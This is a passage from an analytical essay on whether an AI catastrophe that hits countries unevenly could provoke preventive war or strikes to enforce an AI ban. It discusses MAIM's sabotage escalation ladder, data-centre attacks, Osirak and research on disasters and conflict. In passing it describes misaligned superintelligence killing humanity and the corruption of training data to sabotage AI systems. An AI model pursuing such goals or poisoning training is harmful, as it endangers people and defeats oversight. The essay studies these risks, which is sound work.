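Nearly all of this work is about a race that no catastrophe has interrupted. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence assume that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if both assumptions are true, racing invites an attack, because rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence. A country could avoid that risk only if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals did not understand what was at stake or thought they could win the race themselves.

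Their argument is probably stronger after an uneven catastrophe, because leaders would no longer dismiss powerful AI as science fiction, and a country that had lost many of its engineers would not expect to win the race. Rivals might find it easier to keep secrets from the damaged country if it had lost satellites and spies, but its leaders would probably fear the worst about anything they could not see.

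Katzke and Futerman also argue that an attack has to come before the superintelligence exists, because if other countries could still deter its owner afterwards, it never gave a decisive advantage. In the example, China's leaders therefore have a reason to attack only if they think that the American system can't yet disarm them, that a successor will be able to, and that an attack would prevent this.

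The catastrophe could make that last belief more plausible. If only three large American data centres were still running, a few missiles might halt the programme, whereas before the plague an attacker would have had to destroy dozens of data centres. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an attacker might hope to limit the fighting by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. That hope seems less realistic when the country under attack has just lost nearly seven million people and depends on those data centres for its recovery.

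Despite their doubts about preventive war, Rendall and colleagues allow that the United States or China might risk nuclear war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were obviously improving themselves at an explosive rate. If an AI had just saved one country while people in another died, many would believe that this was happening, even though the rescue would not prove it.

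The arguments against war also apply after a catastrophe, though not all of them equally well. Karl Mueller of RAND made several in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He points out that leaders with a motive for war must also decide that force is a good way to deal with their problem. China might have little reason to attack American AI if it planned to copy the technology and put it to better use. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt whether Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built. That doubt would remain after a catastrophe and might grow if an American company's AI had caused it. Copying would be less attractive to a country without the people or electricity to run what it copied.

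### Judging who has gained

Leaders will fight over a coming shift in power only if they believe they can foresee it. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore reach different conclusions about who was ahead. In the model, war or peace depended on whether the expected *q* was 0.5 or 0.58. No intelligence service could estimate a country's chances of winning a future war that precisely.

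Estimates of much simpler things have been badly wrong. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably test its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviet test came the next month.

A catastrophe would make such estimates even harder. A damaged country's leaders might not know how many of their own people had died, let alone how many of their rival's chip engineers had. They would also have to predict which country would recover faster. The surviving AI could be a burden as well as an advantage. RAND (2026) argues that damaging AI incidents may keep happening, so that a country's gain from AI depends on what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. If the American system in the example also caused a financial crash, China's relative decline might be much smaller than its leaders feared.

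Leaders who cannot tell whether they are losing power may have less reason to gamble on preventive war, but Mueller thinks their choice depends on what they believe, whether or not they are right. Sarah Kreps, in another chapter of the same volume, worries most about the period before AGI arrives, when governments may badly misjudge each other's abilities and intentions. They could misjudge each other just as badly in the months after a catastrophe. People who have lost relatives and seen their cities blacked out may find a gloomy forecast easier to believe than a cautious one, and generals who want to act could use the gloomy one to support their case.

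Hacking adds another kind of uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already sabotaged its systems, so that both sides expected to win. Fearon, who also contributed a chapter to the RAND volume, suggests that hacking could instead be a mild force for peace, because two sides that both suspect hackers are inside their systems will have less confidence in any complicated operation. Which of them is right would depend on whether leaders were suspicious enough, and after an AI catastrophe they probably would be, at least about their own computers.

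### A weakened attacker

The country with the strongest reason to fear decline is also the one the catastrophe has damaged most. If the plague cut China's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.3, China would go to war only if the cost were below 2, down from a limit of 5 before the plague, even if it expected to have no chance of winning next year.

A catastrophe would also leave less to win, which could weaken a declining state's incentive to fight. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* adds trade barriers to the model and notes that they may have this effect, because they shrink the resources that the two states divide. If a catastrophe halved the yearly prize but not the cost of war, a state with a *p* of 0.6 and a *q* of 0.5 would fight only if the cost were below 2.5. Desperate shortages might instead strengthen the incentive to fight.

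Weak countries sometimes attack strong ones. Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. The United States had cut off the oil that Japan's navy depended on, and Japanese leaders knew that American shipyards would soon outbuild their own. They attacked in December partly because every month of delay would leave them with less fuel and a stronger enemy. This fits the commitment problem well, although Japan was also trying to conquer China and would not give that up in exchange for oil.

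Japan in 1941 is a weaker example for a country after a catastrophe because its fleet was ready and fully crewed, and no enemy could destroy Tokyo within the hour. A China that had lost a fifth of its people would struggle to assemble an invasion force while soldiers were sick or guarding food stores. It could still fight a nuclear war effectively, since missiles need far fewer people, but that kind of war would do it the most damage.

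A damaged country might find sabotage more tempting, because it could send hackers or agents against its rival's remaining data centres without committing an army. Mueller expects great-power wars to remain the easiest conflicts to deter, because the harm they do is so obvious, but he expects limited or hidden attacks to be harder to deter. Threats of retaliation do not work well on a government that expects nobody to find out what it did. A country that is losing may also be willing to sacrifice its own AI programme in a tit-for-tat exchange if its rival loses a better one. Mueller also warns that small wars can turn into big ones, so leaders should not try such a scheme unless they are ready for the consequences of being found out.

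Uneven damage seems more likely to lead to war through covert sabotage that is discovered than through a deliberate decision to start one. China's leaders might order an attack on the power supply of an American data centre, expecting Washington to blame a fault or a rogue AI. If American investigators traced the attack to China, the president would have to decide how to respond to a country that had tried to cripple the vaccine programme.

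### Submarines and nuclear retaliation

Whether *C* stays near 20 depends on whether the damaged country can still retaliate. If a rival could destroy all of that country's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack, the country would have reason to fear both the attack and the demands the rival might make first.

Fearon argues that even AGI is unlikely to make such an attack possible. North Korea has about 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion. Before 1945, a country's security depended on its wealth and the size of its army. Fearon compares wars of that time to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a richer opponent.

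The strongest reason to doubt that uneven damage would lead to war is that a badly damaged great power should still be able to deter its rivals. If North Korea can deter the United States, a China that had lost a fifth of its people and half its industry should be able to as well, since it would still be far larger and richer than North Korea. Its leaders would then have less to fear from falling behind. They would also care more about China's survival than American leaders would care about conquering it.

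To disarm such a country, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same moment. If the attacker had a 95 percent chance of sinking each of six missile submarines, its chance of sinking all six would be only about 74 percent, and one survivor could destroy several cities. Fearon adds that nobody could rehearse the whole operation, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chance of success. Missile defence would be no more reliable, because the other side could use decoys or smuggle bombs into the attacker's country.

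Submarine crews on patrol might escape a plague, and they could retaliate even without a living government. British prime ministers, for example, write sealed letters that tell submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the state. But patrols usually last only a few months, and a navy that could not find healthy replacement crews or repair its boats would soon have fewer at sea. China has far fewer missile submarines than the United States and relies more on land-based weapons, so its deterrent might suffer more.

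Fearon argues that the other side would have time to respond to most threats. It could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, or even keep submarines in large lakes, where enemy ships cannot follow them. A healthy great power could do all this while its rival was still building new weapons, but a country that could barely keep its hospitals open might not be able to. His argument is therefore strongest in the first months after a catastrophe and would weaken if the rival's AI and industry kept advancing while the damaged country did not recover. That gradual loss might make the damaged country's leaders think about fighting early.

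Fearon points out that the rival would need time too, because even a brilliant weapon design has to be built and tested, and people have to be trained to use it, and the rival would also have lost workers and suppliers. He has no answer for the case where an AI could control the minds of leaders or of the people who handle the weapons, though he notes that there might then be bigger problems than nuclear war.

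Rendall and colleagues argue that even when deterrents work, unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon thinks mutual fear in a crisis is a more likely cause of nuclear war than a calculated decision to attack. In the example, a forecast about American power would probably not lead China's leaders to order a nuclear strike. But if a crisis began for some other reason, such as a dispute over who controlled a damaged port in Taiwan, officers who believed their submarines would not survive much longer would have one more reason to fire before losing them.

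### Promises a weaker country could believe

In the model, a fairly small concession could sometimes prevent a war. If the United States shared the vaccine and helped restart Chinese power stations, and this raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.58, China would have no reason to fight, however little war cost. The help would have to raise China's expected strength next year. A large payment this year would not be enough, because when *q* is 0.5 and war costs less than 5, even giving China the whole prize this year would not keep the peace.

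Mueller thinks that rewards work best when they continue as long as the other side behaves well, and when neither side gains much by breaking the deal. Monthly deliveries of medicine would meet the first condition better than a single shipment. He also discusses leaving one's own AI facilities open to attack so that a rival can punish a broken promise. This would be hard to combine with protecting the facilities and hard to impose on private companies. It would be even harder after a catastrophe in which people's lives depended on those facilities.

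*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by Frelinger and Mueller of RAND (2026), recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances instead of trying to win the AI race. This would involve making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an opponent's new weapons. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, similarly argues that rivals should rely on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threatening to attack each other's AI projects. Resilience seems especially useful because a country that expects to recover from a disaster has less reason to fear falling behind for good. Measures such as spare vaccine factories and backup power would also help in disasters that don't involve AGI.

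Burdette and Demelash's findings imply that leaders are more likely to attack if they are convinced that AGI will be immensely powerful, so what experts tell them could matter as well. Clark sees a dilemma here, because keeping policymakers ignorant is not a good way to prepare them. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell what AGI can do for its armed forces, but he admits that companies seeking investors have strong reasons to oversell it. After a catastrophe, an American president's boasts that AI had made the country unbeatable could frighten China more than the AI itself.

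AI might also help solve the commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might let countries make binding commitments, for example by handing enforcement of a treaty to a system that neither side could alter. The rival AI systems in *AI 2027* make a deal of this kind. But if an AI accident had just devastated their country, people might be unwilling to trust their survival to another AI, particularly if the engineers who understood it best were American.

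## War over whether to ban AI after a catastrophe

The plague in the previous example could also divide governments over whether anyone should keep building advanced AI. Chinese survivors would remember that an AI-run laboratory had caused the deaths of a fifth of their population, and Americans that an AI had designed their vaccine. If Beijing proposed a worldwide ban and Washington refused, or signed and then appeared to cheat, China's leaders might bomb American data centres to prevent a second plague.

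A government that wants a ban fears an AI that nobody controls, so it would worry about a friendly country's project too. Britain might want to stop an American project even if it trusted the American president completely. This motive differs from the fear of decline that drives preventive war, in which a government worries about losing relative power to a rival that controls AI.

The argument that such a dispute could lead to war has three premises:

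1. Opinion about AI splits along national lines.
2. Cheating on a ban is hard to verify.
3. AI sites can be struck, with enough effect to make an attack seem worthwhile.

The country under attack would also have to hit back.

### Who would be on each side

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis imagined a war over whether to build "artilects" (artificial intellects), godlike machines that he expected to become vastly more intelligent than people. Cosmists would want to build them as the next stage of evolution, while Terrans would fear that artilects might exterminate humanity. Terrans would decide to attack before the machines became too clever to stop, and Cosmists would see this coming and arm themselves. De Garis expected the war later this century and thought it would kill billions, partly because the death tolls of major wars had grown as weapons improved. That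 trend is a poor guide, because there has been no world war since 1945.

De Garis's camps also cut across borders. A dispute between Terrans and Cosmists in every city could cause riots, terrorism or civil war, but great powers would fight over it only if one camp controlled one government and its opponents controlled another. A catastrophe that harmed some countries more than others could bring that about. Even so, the plague in the example killed nearly seven million Americans, and many of their relatives would probably support China's ban.

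Reasonable governments could also draw different conclusions from the same disaster. One might decide that AI is too dangerous to build, and another that a careless laboratory needed better security. The United States could plausibly refuse a ban, given President Trump's promise in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" regulation of AI, though his successor might support one after seven million deaths.

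### Why some people would risk war to enforce a ban

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *TIME* in March 2023 for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on training the largest AI systems. Governments would shut down large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and make no exception for their armed forces. If a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. He did not call for nuclear strikes, although some readers thought he had.

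Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers train AI systems without being able to choose precisely which goals the systems will have. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have both reason and ability to kill everyone, and nobody would get a second attempt. Because its builders would die too, nobody could win a race to superintelligence, and any government that understood this would want a ban for its own sake.

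They propose keeping AI chips where international inspectors can monitor them, and limiting anyone outside the system to perhaps eight of the best chips from 2024. Countries would use force only after diplomacy and clear warnings had failed. They hope that no country will break the rules if it knows the others are willing to enforce them.

Their willingness to risk war depends on how they compare two dangers. Let *r* be the probability that a forbidden project would kill everyone if left alone, and *s* the fraction of that risk that a strike would remove. Let *w* be the probability that the strike leads to a nuclear war, and *f* the share of humanity that the war would kill. Ignoring the much smaller number of people killed by the strike itself, attacking leads to fewer expected deaths if

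*r* × *s* > *w* × *f*

Suppose *w* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.5, or about four billion deaths. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table.

| Risk from the project (*r*) | Share of the risk removed (*s*) | *r* × *s* | *w* × *f* | Fewer expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.1 | Do not attack |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.1 | Do not attack |

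Yudkowsky and Soares think *r* is close to 1, so they think a strike is worth the risk of war as long as it would do a lot of good. They could add that survivors of a nuclear war might have descendants, whereas extinction is final. In the second row, someone who put *r* at only 0.1 would also attack if they considered extinction more than twice as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive.

Most of the disagreement is about *r*. A government that estimated *r* at 0.01 would see the same strike as plain aggression and might retaliate in good faith. A catastrophe might not settle the disagreement, because it would prove that AI can kill millions of people, but the survivors would also have seen an AI disaster that did not kill everyone.

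Even for people who are nearly certain of doom, bombing a data centre may not be worth a one-in-five chance of nuclear war if it only delays the project by a few months (last row of the table).

### What inspectors could see

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says that satellites can easily find large undeclared data centres. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a more dangerous system.

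A ban on dangerous abilities would be especially hard to verify. MIRI points out that a model trained to program well will probably also be better at AI research, even if nobody intended it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and people can extend a model's abilities after training by giving it better tools, so a model that passes inspection could break the ban a few months later. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would also struggle to track each other's progress towards superintelligence.

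MIRI wants governments to set the limit much earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, because chips are easier to count than abilities are to measure. Yudkowsky and Soares's limit of eight chips follows the same reasoning. A university with nine chips would break a limit that low. More ordinary activity would count as cheating, and a suspicious government looking for a pretext would have more violations to choose from.

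Inspections would help, but states would have to let the inspectors in. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that a state could obtain access by threatening to sabotage a rival that refused. MIRI calls this circular because, without inspections, the state would not know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten a target unrelated to AI, such as a port, but that would look a lot like blackmail.

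### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for controlling AI by threat of force is mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which does not assume a catastrophe or a ban. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

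Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They think great powers should instead expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance. The clearest trigger for sabotage would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. They argue that the threat of sabotage already exists by default, because no great power would wait for a rival to dominate it or to lose control of a superintelligence.

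Their escalation ladder has five steps:

1. Espionage: reading developers' messages and breaking into their devices.
2. Covert sabotage: corrupting training data, stealing models or making chips fail more often.
3. Overt cyberattacks: deleting code, or disabling a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. Wider hostilities: attacks on many data centres, or threats against targets unrelated to AI.

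The authors think physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. To keep the threats from causing a war, they want rivals to agree in advance on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of an invasion. They also want data centres built far from cities, and an understanding that nobody will bury them. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, but even a rumour of one might alarm a rival.

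Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will eventually lead to slow AI progress under joint supervision, not a permanent halt. A group of countries enforcing a ban could still use the same escalation ladder, starting with the mildest step.

The lower steps would be harder to contain after a catastrophe. Cutting power to a data centre might also cut it to a hospital that was already short of fuel. Covert sabotage works best if the victim blames ordinary faults, but engineers who had just lived through an AI disaster might take a strange fault for the start of another disaster. Corrupting training data could even produce a system that misbehaves in ways its operators do not expect.

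Some of the lower steps might not be available. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A catastrophe makes this more likely because it would give countries a strong reason to protect their data centres from rogue AI and criminals. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted such defences regardless of who was responsible for the attack. These defences would also keep out a foreign government's hackers, so a government that wanted to stop a project would have to either accept it or bomb it.

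### RAND's objections and the authors' replies

Within days of the proposal, RAND published a response, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). Michael Mazarr summarises its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not believable. Intelligence about a rival's progress would also be too poor to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. A country might also race faster to build a superintelligence that could block an attack, hoping to finish before the attack came. The RAND researchers fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

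They also doubt that a state would give up its project to avoid sabotage. A state that stops loses the project, which is about what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself, since bad intelligence and sudden breakthroughs could provoke an attack whether or not any state had a doctrine for one. They reject RAND's description of the threats as coercive, arguing that a state seeking total dominance through AI is already coercing everyone else, and they compare sabotage to self-defence. They also think threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival, because the rival would have to spend heavily on defence and would reveal its intentions by continuing despite repeated warnings.

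The two sides also disagree about how clear a red line has to be. The forecaster Peter Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence works partly because its red line is clear, since everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has tested the threat.

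That example is only partly reassuring. A foreign government can avoid crossing the American red line by leaving the power grid alone, but a company could cross an AI red line without noticing while trying to build a better programming assistant. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would have time to talk, because most projections say an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. MIRI takes seriously the possibility that it would happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

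The strongest objection, at least before a catastrophe, is probably that attacks would not hit enough targets. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continued more slowly. Even unrestricted hacking or physical strikes did not stop AI development in any game the writer had seen. The sample is small and informal, but it suggests that *s* in the earlier formula could be low.

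MIRI therefore thinks MAIM would have to rely on the threat of wider punishment, which is much more likely to escalate. That threat would be less necessary if a catastrophe had left only a few large data centres to hit, as in the plague example.

### Restraint instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", starts with the United States and China promising not to attack each other's AI programmes. Each would watch the other closely and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind. They would also make their societies harder to disrupt, for example by improving cybersecurity and preparing to run essential services after an attack.

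Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, who want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that threats keep working, he wants countries to hide, disperse and harden their AI data centres so that an attack would achieve little. He argues that nuclear deterrence kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emptive but say that critics are wrong to judge it by the standards of nuclear retaliation.

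Mazarr is confident because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and uneven progress, with no single moment at which one country could dominate the rest. The greater danger is a series of separate AI disasters, few of which a rival government would have caused deliberately, so bombing its data centres would do little to prevent them.

His approach is better suited to a government that fears its rival's power than to one that fears AI itself. If China's leaders thought any advanced laboratory could cause another plague by accident, an American promise not to attack them would not help, and they would be trying to stop continued investment in AI. Dispersing data centres would also make a ban harder to verify. But resilience could make a second accident less frightening.

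### The Corked Bottle

A catastrophe could instead frighten every government into the same response. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke et al., 2025), describes eight futures, developed with the help of 26 expert interviews and chosen for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood. In one, "The Corked Bottle", an AI incident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, leads to a treaty, signed by both the United States and China, that restricts AGI development and opens data centres to international monitoring.

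RAND's newsletter summary, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), describes this scenario as one in which the world halts AGI development. In the full report, however, both countries evade the treaty and keep funding AGI work, though at a slower pace, because they fear accidents but also want the advantages. Monitoring is patchy, so each watches for signs of cheating, such as unexpected scientific breakthroughs or a sudden rise in economic growth. In the earlier version that Pavel and colleagues showed their interviewees, fear of AGI led to strict rules that stopped its development.

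The report's counterpart to this future is "Mushroom Cloud Computing", in which war stops AI development without an AI accident or a treaty. China fears that the United States is pulling permanently ahead and that American chip controls are severely damaging its economy, so it takes radical action, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. The fighting could then escalate out of control.

The table sets these two futures beside the war over a ban.

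| Assumption | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing | War over a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaders fear | AI accidents and each other's cheating | Falling behind for good | Another AI disaster |
| Who is ahead in AI | Several countries are close | The United States | A country that rejects the ban or seems to break it |
| Agreement on AI | A treaty with patchy monitoring | None | A ban that some refuse or do not trust |
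| What force could achieve | Nobody tries it | Control of key sites would hold back a rival | Strikes would stop or greatly delay the work |

Cheating is also hard to verify in the peaceful future, so the second premise alone does not lead to war. The more important difference is that the two great powers in "The Corked Bottle" are in similar positions. Both fear accidents, want AGI and cheat, so neither has fallen hopelessly behind, and neither could accuse the other without drawing scrutiny to itself. A country that stopped its research completely and then discovered that the other had continued would have a much stronger motive to attack.

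Pavel and colleagues assume that the first warning incident happens before AGI has spread widely and that building it remains expensive, so a treaty among a few countries can still restrict it. If small groups could build AGI cheaply, a government that wanted to enforce a ban might have to consider strikes in dozens of countries.

Even with these assumptions, they think the peace is stable for the moment but always close to breaking down. They compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither cheated. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is a little more hopeful. His game-theoretic models suggest that shared risks, such as misuse and AI systems with the wrong goals, could create conditions for countries to cooperate in limiting the spread of AGI.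 A catastrophe would make those risks much easier to believe in, but it would favour cooperation only if governments still thought they shared the risks.

### Israel's strike on Osirak

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel believed Iraq would use it to make material for nuclear weapons. The raid killed ten Iraqis and a French technician. The United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, but Iraq did not strike back at the time, and no wider war followed.

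Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 shows that a government can use force against a dangerous technology without the fighting spreading. But Iraq was already at war with Iran, had no nuclear weapons and could do little to hurt Israel. Its programme also had only one large reactor, which a single raid could destroy. If China bombed American data centres, it would be attacking a country with thousands of nuclear warheads and many more sites to hit. The first raid would probably not destroy them all, and American forces would be on full alert for the second.

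The raid may not have worked in the long run either. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and more determined weapons programme. Others think it gained time, and Iraq had still not built a bomb when the Gulf War of 1991 ended the effort. An AI project might recover faster, because engineers can keep copies of a trained model in several places. But they would still need a large data centre to train its successor, and that would be harder to hide than a laboratory.

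Hendrycks and Khoja prefer a different comparison, American pre-emption of Iran's nuclear work. They made the comparison in September 2025, and within six months the United States was at war with Iran. The two countries had other disputes, so this does not show that strikes on nuclear sites caused the war, but the example is weak support for the idea that such a campaign can be kept limited.

Hendrycks and colleagues mention that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. If the United States would not attack a large country that had no nuclear weapons, it seems unlikely that either government would casually attack one that has hundreds. A catastrophe might make them more willing to attack, but retaliation would be just as deadly.

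Governments enforcing a ban would find it easier to strike a small country, as Israel did when it struck Iraq, but such an attack could still draw in a great power. If China bombed an American company's data centre in a Gulf state, it might expect the United States only to protest. The American president would have to decide whether to accept the loss of the building, and perhaps of the Americans who worked there, or to defend the site with American forces.

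## What past disasters show about war between states

Many people assume that the survivors of a great disaster will fight over what is left. If so, a war could follow an AI catastrophe even if no government blamed another, feared falling behind or wanted to ban AI. For example, if criminals used AI to design a crop disease that destroyed most of the world's wheat and rice, governments that had run out of grain might attack those that still had stocks.

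The assumption contains three claims, and different evidence would count against each:

- Scarcity gives a motive. This would be wrong if countries with shortages started no more wars than others, or if war could not bring them what they lacked.
- Collapse removes restraint. This would be wrong if governments in disarray turned inward and avoided quarrels abroad.
- Weakness invites attack. This would be wrong if rivals usually left a stricken country alone.

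Researchers who study disasters and conflict have mostly had to rely on evidence from earthquakes, storms and floods. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (2019), a review of their work, concludes that such disasters are unlikely to cause wars between states.

### Attacks on weakened countries

In *When Disaster Strikes* (2010), the political scientist Travis Nelson looked for countries that had attacked a rival after a disaster. He used EM-DAT, an international database, to identify disasters that killed at least 10,000 people, then checked whether conflicts between states followed. According to *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010), a summary of his study, he found no case since 1950 in which an opponent started a conflict with a country recovering from a disaster.

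Disasters this large are rare, so the absence of attacks is less conclusive than it sounds. If there had been 50 of them, for example, and the true rate was one attack for every 17 disasters, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attacks. The disasters were also small compared with the catastrophes in these scenarios. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people in a country of 100 million kills 0.01 percent of the population and usually does little damage to the army, so a rival would gain little by attacking. Nelson's result is good evidence that ordinary disasters do not lead rivals to attack, but weaker evidence about what rivals would do if a country lost a fifth of its people.

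Rivals sometimes help each other instead. In August 1999, an earthquake in northwestern Turkey killed more than 17,000 people, and Greece sent rescuers. Turkey did the same for Greece when an earthquake hit Athens three weeks later. In *Avalanches and Olive Branches*, Akcinaroglu, DiCicco and Radziszewski (2011) compared this rivalry with the one between India and Pakistan by systematically coding texts and statistically analyzing how each relationship changed. They found that public sympathy after an earthquake can make it politically damaging for leaders to stay hostile. Routine violence, including between religious or ethnic communities, discourages that sympathy, which helps explain why the two rivalries developed differently.

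Others doubt that the earthquakes did much for Greece and Turkey. Ilan Kelman, who studies disaster diplomacy, says in Diplomatic Courier's *A friend in need temporarily* that the two governments were already talking, and that relations improved in spite of the disaster. The publicity led people to demand quick results, and when none came, opponents could ask why their government was dealing with the enemy. *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, adds that the improvement did not last. IPS Journal's *A diplomatic ray of hope amidst a disaster* reports that no other disaster produced such a turnaround, not even the 2005 Kashmir earthquake, which killed more than 86,000 people. An AI catastrophe therefore seems unlikely to reconcile the United States and China by itself, though it might speed up talks that had already begun.

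### Governments in trouble at home

Nelson found that countries hit by disasters sometimes start conflicts with other states. This happened most often when the disaster had set off or worsened civil conflict and the government had handled the recovery very badly.

In Pakistan, a disaster in 1970 was followed by war with India in 1971. A cyclone killed at least 300,000 people in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, and the slow relief effort angered survivors. A month later, a party that wanted autonomy for the region won the national election. The army tried to crush the movement, and millions of people fled to India, which armed the rebels. In December 1971, Pakistan bombed Indian airfields. Indian troops had already been fighting inside East Pakistan for about two weeks, so who started the war depends on which event a researcher treats as the start. The cyclone was at most one cause, since many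 East Pakistanis had resented their government for years.

In *Disasters and the dynamics of interstate rivalry*, Lee, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) studied pairs of rival states from 1900 to 2010 and found that sudden disasters shortened the time between their militarised disputes. They argue that leaders who fail to prepare for a disaster, or who bungle the response, may pick a quarrel abroad to distract the public. This happened most often between rivals with serious internal strife and several other rivalries.

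This is compatible with Nelson's result, because a militarised dispute can be as minor as a threat or a show of force. Together, the two studies suggest that disasters make confrontations more common but seldom lead to war, and that the stricken country may be more likely than its rivals to start one. After an AI catastrophe, that country could be China or the United States, since both have several rivals and either might face unrest. But a leader who wants a distraction usually wants a low-risk one, and a confrontation with a nuclear power could be far more dangerous than the anger at home.

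Fear of the next disaster could be a separate cause of conflict. Bas and McLean (2021), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that if two states expect a future disaster to change the balance of power between them, they may fight before it happens, because of the same commitment problem that can lead to preventive war. They tried to separate the effect of disaster risk from the effect of actual disasters, and found that countries at greater risk were more likely to have conflicts with other states. After one AI catastrophe, governments would probably expect more, and they would have no earlier ones from which to estimate the risk.

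### Fighting over what is left

Experiments give some support to the idea that scarcity makes people aggressive. De Dreu, Gross and Reddmann (2022), in *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, had 210 people play a game in which three attackers faced three defenders. In each round, every player received 20 units of money and chose how much to spend on the contest. If the attackers spent more in total than the defenders, they took everything the defenders had kept. Otherwise, everyone kept what they had not spent.

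In some rounds, players also had a 40 percent chance of losing the money they kept. When attackers faced this risk, they spent an average of 11.0 units on attacking, up from 7.8. They won 76 percent of rounds, up from 39 percent, but still ended up poorer. De Dreu and colleagues also analysed historical disputes and found that states more often fought to change the status quo after economic and climatic instability.

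The rules of the experiment made attacking unusually attractive. The 40 percent risk applied to the money players kept but not to money they won by attacking, and defenders could not strike back. If China invaded a neighbour because of the crop disease, it would probably find the same disease in the neighbour's fields. If it attacked the United States or Russia, retaliation could destroy its cities.

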